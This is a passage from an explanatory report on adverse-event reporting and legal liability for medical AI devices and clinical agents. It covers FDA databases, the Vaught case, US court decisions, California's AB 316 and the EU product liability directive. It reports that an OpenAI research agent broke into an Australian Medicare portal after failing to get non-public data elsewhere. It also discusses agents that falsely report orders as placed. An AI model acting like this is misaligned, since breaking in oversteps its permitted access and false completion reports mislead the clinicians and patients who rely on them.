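Reports that do reach the FDA have long gone into a public database called MAUDE. Babic and colleagues searched it for AI devices that the agency cleared between 2010 and 2023 and found 943 reports linked to 823 devices. More than 98% of the reports concerned fewer than five devices, compared with about 85% for devices without AI. Most involved two products, a laboratory machine that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor that works with a phone app.

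As with hospital incident reports, a large number of reports doesn't show that those two products are the most dangerous. Babic and colleagues point out that the two manufacturers may have been more diligent in reporting. A lack of reports is just as hard to interpret. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined 691 AI devices and found 489 reports, which covered only 36 of the devices. The other 655 may have worked well, or their users may not have noticed errors or known where to report them.

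Many of the reports lack basic facts, and those about AI devices lack them more often than others:

| Missing information | Reports on AI devices | Reports on devices in general |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether a health professional reported it | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

The 73% figure may be a little high, because the paper's counts of blank and uninformative entries add up to 610 of 943, or 65%. Either way, an investigator often couldn't tell whether a doctor or a patient had made the report. The date matters especially for an agent, because without it nobody can work out which version of the model was running.

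Even the death classification was unreliable. Manufacturers had applied it to two of the 943 reports, both involving the glucose monitor. In one, the family had said the death was unrelated to the device, and in the other, nothing suggested that the device was involved.

In *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) had a language model classify a larger set of 1,841 reports on AI devices up to July 2025, using each report's text, and compared its classifications with the manufacturers'. The model and the manufacturer disagreed on whether the event was a death, an injury or a malfunction in 119 reports, about 6%. They disagreed far more often on what had gone wrong with the device, which manufacturers describe by choosing from 487 codes. In a sample of the disagreements, human reviewers who had a preference favored the model's choice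 of problem code 74% of the time.

In one of the reports, a stroke patient who couldn't speak or understand speech vomited and stopped breathing inside an MRI scanner. Staff hadn't seen her distress because of the camera's position, and they couldn't revive her. The manufacturer filed the event as an injury, but all four human reviewers thought it should have been filed as a death. Nothing in the description involves the scanner's AI. Li and colleagues also found that many reports coded as "poor quality image" described a faulty ultrasound probe. Counts of reports about AI devices therefore include hardware faults. In the earlier set that Lyell and colleagues studied, 82% of the events involved problems acquiring the data the AI needed, and only 11% involved the device itself, including its algorithm.

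The reporting categories suit hardware better than software that learns from data. Babic and colleagues give the example of a model that works less well for one group of patients, or gets worse as the patients change. Such a model may not fail on any particular day. An agent's occasional false reports that a task is complete would be just as hard to categorize.

In March 2026, the FDA launched a system for publishing these reports in real time, and planned to move device reports into it by the end of May. In *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), the law firm Morgan Lewis expects the system to include device reports going back to 1986, whereas MAUDE offers only the last decade, and to let users sort and chart them. That should help a hospital's safety team search for earlier problems with a product. But the duties to report haven't changed, so the system will mostly publish the same incomplete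 reports sooner.

Manufacturers don't always meet those duties either. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026) describes a study of medical devices in general, which found that the FDA had let some companies file "incomplete, inaccurate, and delayed" information. The researchers estimated that at least 12,000 events were missing from the count as a result.

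### The company that found its own agent's error

Sometimes the firm that runs an AI agent is the first to discover what it did. On June 19, 2026, an internal OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events that followed, using emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

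| Date | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent fails to get non-public data from one government body, then breaks into the Medicare portal | 0 |
| August 12 | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the breach after reviewing old agent runs | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| September 11 | The agency's staff notice the email | 84 |
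| September 15 | The agency confirms the weakness in its portal | 88 |
| September 19 | The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials have been told | 92 |

The portal held statistics, and OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient-level records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The agent wasn't working in an EHR, so the case isn't evidence of how often agents make clinical errors. It does show how long a report can take even when the company sending it knows what happened.

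OpenAI caused most of the delay. It took up to 54 days to find the breach among billions of runs, which is understandable, but the further 29 days it took to tell anyone in the Australian government are harder to excuse. It then emailed a report of a "security vulnerability" to an address meant for security tips from the public, and staff read it about a day and a half later during a routine check of the inbox.

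The Australian government has accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review and intends to legislate in 2027. It plans a regulator that could penalize companies for failing to report cybersecurity incidents "rapidly". The recommendation on AI safety reports, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), was only to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", although the headline of a Reuters story carried by the Express Tribune, *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026), announced mandatory reporting. The planned rules would clearly cover a break-in, but they might not cover a wrong drug order unless the law also applies to agents that misbehave without breaching security.

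A hospital could face the same delay if its agent's vendor reviewed old runs and found that a model had been misreading potassium protocols since the spring. Device rules might require the vendor to tell the FDA, but they don't guarantee that the right person at each hospital would hear in time to check the patients. The hospital's contract can require the vendor to call a named safety officer within a set number of days and provide a list of every affected order.

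## Who is held liable for a wrong action

In December 2017, RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, gave the wrong drug to Charlene Murphey, a 75-year-old patient waiting for a scan. Murphey had been prescribed Versed, a sedative, but Vaught injected vecuronium, which paralyzes the muscles, including those used for breathing. According to ECRI's *Avoiding the blame game in preventing medical errors*, nobody was watching Murphey as she waited, and staff revived her too late to prevent brain death.

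Vaught had taken the drug from an electronic medication cabinet, a locked machine that releases drugs to nurses. KFF Health News' *In Nurse’s Trial, Investigator Says Hospital Bears ‘Heavy’ Responsibility for Patient Death* reports that she typed "VE", but the cabinet listed Versed under its generic name, midazolam. When Versed didn't come up, she used an override that unlocked many more drugs and typed "VE" again, and vecuronium came up. In March 2022, a jury convicted her of gross neglect and negligent homicide.

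### The hospital's part in the death

Prosecutors called the override reckless. Vaught testified that nurses at Vanderbilt used overrides every day because a 2017 upgrade to the EHR had caused long delays at the cabinets and the hospital had told nurses to work around them. Vanderbilt has never confirmed or denied this, but a former colleague called by the prosecution also described the delays and said nurses could use overrides to get past them. If they were right, the override no longer warned anyone of danger, much like the alerts that UCSF staff had learned to dismiss.

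Vanderbilt didn't report the error to state or federal regulators, although the law required it to. According to a federal investigation described by the TV station WBIR, a Vanderbilt doctor told the medical examiner's office that the patient had died of bleeding and that talk of a medication error was "hearsay". The office declined to investigate, and the death certificate listed natural causes. A hospital spokesman stressed that Vanderbilt had reported the death within 40 minutes, before reaching a definitive conclusion. That timing might explain the first call, but not why the hospital failed to correct the account later.

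The hospital fired Vaught and reached a settlement that barred Murphey's family from discussing the death publicly. An anonymous tip in October 2018 led to a surprise federal inspection, according to a UTCLE timeline, and the inspectors' report made the error public the next month. Federal officials threatened to suspend the hospital's Medicare payments but relented after it submitted a correction plan, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Former Vanderbilt nurse indicted on reckless homicide charge after fatal medication error*.

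Tennessee's health department closed its case against Vaught without action, then reversed itself and revoked her license. A state investigator testified that the department believed Vanderbilt carried "a heavy burden of responsibility". It took no action against the hospital because, according to one of its lawyers, it could discipline only gross negligence.

Vaught made a serious mistake of her own. The name of the drug she injected didn't match the order, and delays at the cabinet didn't prevent her from reading the label. But her conviction didn't fix the cabinet's search function or the routine overrides, and it may have made errors harder to find. Nurses across the country feared that the case would set a precedent, and a nurse who expects to be prosecuted has a strong reason not to report a mistake.

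### The moral crumple zone

Vaught's lawyer argued that the hospital had made her a scapegoat. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2016) describes a similar pattern in accidents involving automation, in which a person with little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. According to a summary by EPIC, an organization that promotes ethnography, the technology keeps its reputation "at the expense of the nearest human operator".

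The term fits Vaught only partly, because she was holding the drug and could have checked it. It fits better when a doctor signs an agent's plausible draft order for 20 mEq of potassium in the wrong patient's chart. If the hospital also expects the doctor to approve dozens of drafts an hour, the signature mainly determines who is named as responsible for the error.

Elish's idea helps explain who gets blamed, but not how much of that blame they deserve. There is evidence that reviewers miss many errors in AI drafts, so even when a doctor signs for an obvious overdose, there is reason to ask why the hospital relied so heavily on that signature.

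### Whom an injured patient can sue

Criminal trials over medical errors are rare, and an injured patient is much more likely to bring a civil suit for money. To win a US negligence case, the patient has to prove that the defendant had a duty to take care, did less than that duty required, and injured the patient as a result. Mello and Guha (2024), in *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, explain how courts apply these rules to software. The main routes differ in whom the patient sues and what the patient must prove:

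| Route | Defendant | What the patient must prove | Difficulty with an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malpractice | The doctor or another clinician | A competent colleague would have acted differently, and the mistake caused the harm | Following the agent may have been reasonable |
| Liability for staff | The hospital, as employer | An employee was negligent at work | An agent isn't an employee, and many US doctors aren't employed by the hospital either |
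| The hospital's own negligence | The hospital | It was careless in choosing, setting up or maintaining a system | The patient needs to know what the hospital knew |
| Product liability | The company that made the software | The product was defective and caused the harm | Courts may not treat software as a product, and the defect is hard to identify |

In most states, a patient who sues a manufacturer must also show that a reasonable, safer design was available and that the injury was foreseeable. For the overdose, an ordinary dose limit would be a good candidate for a safer design. A safer design is harder to propose for a language model that occasionally reports an order it never placed, although a program that checks for the order before the agent reports success might qualify.

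Federal law protects device makers from some state injury claims over devices the FDA has reviewed. The Supreme Court has applied this protection mainly to devices that went through full premarket approval, which requires more evidence than the 510(k) process. Most authorized AI devices came through 510(k), so few of their makers can rely on this protection.

### What courts have decided about software

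Mello and Guha reviewed 803 court cases and studied 51 decisions about physical injuries involving AI or other software, in health care and elsewhere. Those decisions show what judges have had to resolve, but not how often patients win, because many claims never reach a judge and a settlement like Vanderbilt's can keep the facts secret.

The closest precedent for a false completion is *Lowe v. Cerner*. Doctors using Cerner's drug-management software believed they had scheduled medication when they hadn't. The court let stand a claim that the screen's design was defective. The patient's lawyers could point to a particular screen, but lawyers in a case about an agent's false completion would have to explain why a language model produced one untrue sentence that an expert might be unable to reproduce.

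The 2023 case *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems* is more relevant to sign-off. Heart-screening software rated a young adult as "normal" despite a family history of congenital heart defects. The physicians followed the rating, and the patient died weeks later. The court let the case against the physicians go to trial on the allegation that they should have questioned the result or reached the right answer themselves. But it dismissed the ordinary negligence claim against the developer. The developer's license gave physicians the final decision, and under state law the developer wasn't a health care provider.

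If other courts follow *Sampson*, a vendor could protect itself by requiring a click from a doctor, even if it knew that doctors often clicked without noticing errors. But courts disagree about claims against developers. Some have allowed them, while one court, in a case outside medicine, held that algorithms aren't products and that liability might conflict with free speech.

Software that isn't a medical device may sometimes be easier to sue over. In *Ambrose v. St. Joseph's Hospital of Atlanta*, patients alleged that the hospital had failed to update the software on a surgical microscope. Because the software managed administrative functions, they could sue for ordinary negligence instead of malpractice. A patient harmed when an agent failed to book an appointment might try to sue for ordinary negligence too, even though the agent's administrative purpose keeps it outside the FDA's rules.

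The most common obstacle for plaintiffs in these cases was showing how or why the software made an error, even when they could show that it had. For the 200 mEq order, a patient would have to prove which part of the system produced the wrong dose, and might be unable to if the hospital kept only an ordinary audit log.

The case law hasn't become much clearer since. HLC's *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* finds that no clear framework has emerged for claims against AI developers. No court seems to have published a decision yet about an order that an AI agent placed in a patient's record.

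### How jurors see a doctor who used AI

Juries usually decide malpractice cases that go to trial, and experiments suggest that an AI's advice affects how jurors judge the doctor. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave 2,000 US adults scenarios in which a doctor accepted or rejected an AI's treatment advice and the patient was harmed. When the AI had recommended standard care, doctors who accepted the advice faced less risk of liability than those who rejected it. When it had recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice did not similarly reduce the doctor's risk.

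In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) tested how people judge a radiologist who misses an abnormality. Participants were more likely to side against the radiologist if an AI had found the abnormality. Telling them how often the AI was wrong reduced this effect.

These experiments used short written scenarios, while real jurors hear evidence for days and discuss it with one another. Still, the second experiment suggests that if a hospital's automatic checker warned about the potassium order and Dr. Lee dismissed the warning, the saved warning could hurt Dr. Lee in court. The defense would need to show how often the checker's warnings were false, which is another reason for a hospital to measure that rate.

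### Who pays under the vendor's contract

The contract between a hospital and its vendor can matter as much as the verdict. An indemnification clause sets out when one side must cover the other's losses, and a liability cap limits how much it must pay. Suppose that a patient wins $2 million from a hospital after an overdose caused by the vendor's model, and the contract caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees of $150,000:

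$2,000,000 − $150,000 = $1,850,000 left for the hospital

Mello and Guha suggest that developers should pay for errors in a model's output and hospitals for errors caused by poor deployment or misuse. This division is sensible but hard to apply, as the potassium order shows. The developer would be responsible for a miscalculation and the hospital for a mistyped protocol, so they would first have to agree on the cause. The developer might also call it misuse when a doctor signs a draft without checking the arithmetic. A good contract would define terms such as misuse and give both sides access to the agent's logs.

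They also recommend that contracts set minimum insurance, specify how the hospital must monitor the tool, and require the developer to explain how to test it. When they wrote in 2024, many developers were competing for hospitals' business, so hospitals had room to bargain. A hospital that gets its agent from its EHR vendor has less room to bargain, because changing EHRs takes years.

### The defense that California removed

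Since January 1, 2026, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from claiming in their defense that the AI autonomously caused the harm. This rule could apply to the vendor, which developed the agent, the hospital, which may have modified it, and Dr. Lee, who used it.

The law was mostly a precaution. The California Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had used the argument successfully (*AB 316 (Krell)*, 2025). It gave the example of Air Canada, whose chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline called the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay $812.02.

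Business groups objected that the bill might stop defendants from presenting any evidence about an AI. Legislators then amended it to clarify that defendants can still present evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of others, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. In the potassium case, the hospital could still blame the vendor's model, the vendor could blame the hospital's protocol, and both could blame Dr. Lee.

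The patient would still have to prove a case against at least one of them, and a group that supported the bill acknowledged that the bill did nothing to make this easier. However, vendors may have difficulty arguing that such an error was unforeseeable, because published tests have repeatedly found agents that ordered wrong doses or reported actions they hadn't taken.

### A new European law for defective software

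European patients will soon have an easier case against manufacturers. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. It makes manufacturers liable for injuries from defective products even if they weren't careless, and it covers products first put on sale or into use on or after December 9, 2026.

The directive explicitly counts software as a product, so a patient won't have to argue that an agent is one. A company counts as the manufacturer if it develops the agent, sells it under its own name or develops it for its own use. The supplier of a defective component can be liable too, and that probably includes the developer of the language model.

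A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety a person is entitled to expect. Courts must consider how people can be expected to use it, how it interacts with other products and whether it continues to learn. If a vendor could have predicted that busy doctors would miss errors in the orders its agent drafts, that is part of foreseeable use, although the vendor might argue that the agent only drafts orders and is safe when a doctor reads them carefully.

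Three other rules are especially important for agents:

- A manufacturer that controls an agent's updates is responsible for defects they introduce, and for failing to supply updates needed for safety.
- If someone else's mistake contributed to the injury, the manufacturer still owes the patient the full amount.
- No contract can limit what the manufacturer owes the injured person, so a damages cap like the one in Doctronic's terms would be void.

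The patient must still prove the defect, the injury and the link between them, but the directive makes each step easier. Once a patient has shown that the claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant does not disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule or if an obvious malfunction caused the injury. If the product was defective and the injury is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the injury.

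In complex cases, the court must also presume the defect or the link if the patient shows that it is likely but faces excessive difficulty in proving it despite the disclosed evidence. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. It can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time, unless a country has removed that defense.

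The disclosure rule covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal", so a vendor that routinely deletes an agent's prompts after a month may have nothing left to disclose. The patient could then rely on the presumption for complex cases, but would still need enough evidence to show that a defect was likely. A European hospital therefore has as much reason as an American one to keep its own copy of the prompts.

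The directive also covers only certain kinds of harm, mainly death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm and damage to private property or data. It doesn't require a company that sells an agent under its own brand to compensate people for purely financial losses, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). The man in London with the false diabetes diagnosis would probably have had no claim even if he had lived in the EU, since he was only briefly worried. Northern Ireland is the only part of the UK that has to adopt the directive, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*.

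### Not every country will be ready

Each EU country has to write the directive into its own law by December 9, and many will be late. In late summer, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, twelve others had drafts, seven had taken early steps, and five had made no known progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026). *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that Austria's government still hadn't sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline.

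A patient in a country that misses the deadline can't simply use the directive against a private company. An agent already on the market can also remain under the old rules. Germany will keep applying its existing law to products marketed up to and including December 8, according to A&O Shearman's *Update on product liability law*. In the first years, lawyers may have to argue whether a heavily updated agent is still the product the hospital bought.

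The national laws will also differ. According to *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025), Finland's draft omits the defense that nobody could have discovered the defect, while Germany keeps it. Denmark's draft lets courts order a company to compile new documents from its existing information, while Finland's limits such orders to existing evidence. If an agent's actions are spread across several logs, a compiled timeline could be much more useful to a patient than the raw files.

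The directive leaves claims against careless hospitals and doctors to national law. The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October 2026 debate in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new AI liability rules. Arba Kokalari, a center-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. But the Act mainly regulates how companies build and run AI systems, which is a separate question from how an injured patient is compensated.

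### The potassium order under both systems

Suppose the 200 mEq order reaches the patient and causes a cardiac arrest. No court has decided such a case, so the table gives the most likely claims under the rules above. It uses California as the American example and assumes that the EU country has adopted the directive.

| What happened | California | EU |
|---|---|---|
| The model miscalculated and Dr. Lee signed the draft | Malpractice claim against Dr. Lee, and against the hospital if it employs Dr. Lee. The vendor points to the signature | Claim against the vendor, which owes the full amount despite the signature. Dr. Lee and the hospital may also be liable under national law |
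| The model miscalculated and the agent placed the order alone | Claim against the hospital for allowing unreviewed orders, and against the vendor if the patient can identify the defect | Claim against the vendor, probably with a presumption of defect |
| An administrator typed 100 instead of 10 into the protocol | Claim against the hospital for its employee's mistake | Claim against the hospital under national law |
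| The hospital built the agent, and the model miscalculated | Claim against the hospital, and possibly the model's supplier | Claim against the hospital as manufacturer, and possibly the model's supplier |

The pharmacist who released the drug and the nurse who gave it could face claims in any of these cases, because 200 mEq should have looked wrong to them too. The hospital, as their employer, would normally have to pay for their mistakes, so the patient has a good chance of compensation under either system. The main difference is that the European patient can more easily make the software company pay, whereas the American case is likely to center on the clinicians and the hospital.

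When the administrator mistyped the protocol, the vendor could argue that its agent followed instructions. The patient could respond that a safe agent would have refused to order 200 mEq regardless of the protocol. The patient could make this argument in both systems, and it is strong because dose limits are inexpensive and common. Correcting a number in a protocol probably wouldn't make the hospital a manufacturer, because the directive requires a substantial modification.

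A European hospital that built its own agent might have another defense. The directive covers a product that its maker puts into use "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays for it. A tax-funded hospital could argue that treating patients isn't commercial, and courts would have to decide.

The two systems differ more when the agent orders 20 mEq for the wrong patient and Dr. Lee signs. If the draft gave no hint of the mix-up, an American jury might decide that a competent doctor would have signed it too. The hospital could argue that it had chosen a reputable product and followed its instructions, and the vendor could argue that the patient couldn't explain why the agent had switched charts. The patient could lose against all three. In the EU, the patient wouldn't need to show that anyone was careless, and a court could well consider acting on the wrong chart an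 obvious malfunction.

A false completion leaves the patient's low potassium untreated. If an abnormal heart rhythm follows, the defendants will argue that the patient's illness would have caused it anyway. An American patient would usually need an expert to show that the potassium would probably have prevented it. A European court could presume that the missing potassium caused the abnormal rhythm, since that is a typical result of untreated low potassium, and the vendor would then have to disprove it. Under either system, the patient would first need evidence that Dr. Lee had asked for the order and that the agent had reported placing it.

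Neither system does much about errors that cause little harm. Mello and Guha write that a hospital's legal risk depends partly on the chance that an injury leads to compensation, and the injury's severity affects that chance. Most of the harm that reviewers found in Spokane was minor, and few lawyers would take a case over a delayed appointment that caused no injury. A vendor whose agent loses thousands of orders could therefore face only a handful of lawsuits.

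### Bills in Congress

Several federal proposals would make AI developers easier to sue, but none is law. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the CLAIM Act on October 7, 2026, and that it would help third parties sue developers. A patient harmed by a hospital's agent would seem to be a third party, because the patient has no contract with the developer. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes the act as draft legislation.

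The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that the act wouldn't override stronger state laws and that most of its measures wouldn't take effect for 18 months. The draft is part of an effort to regulate the most advanced AI, so a small company that builds a medical agent on another firm's model might not count as the developer. It is also unclear whether an agent's failure to place an order counts as an "action".

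A Senate draft from September would give AI companies a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions. It would also override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Depending on its final wording, the bill could override California's ban on blaming the AI. Californian patients might then have a clearer claim against the developer, but the hospital might again be able to defend itself by blaming the AI.
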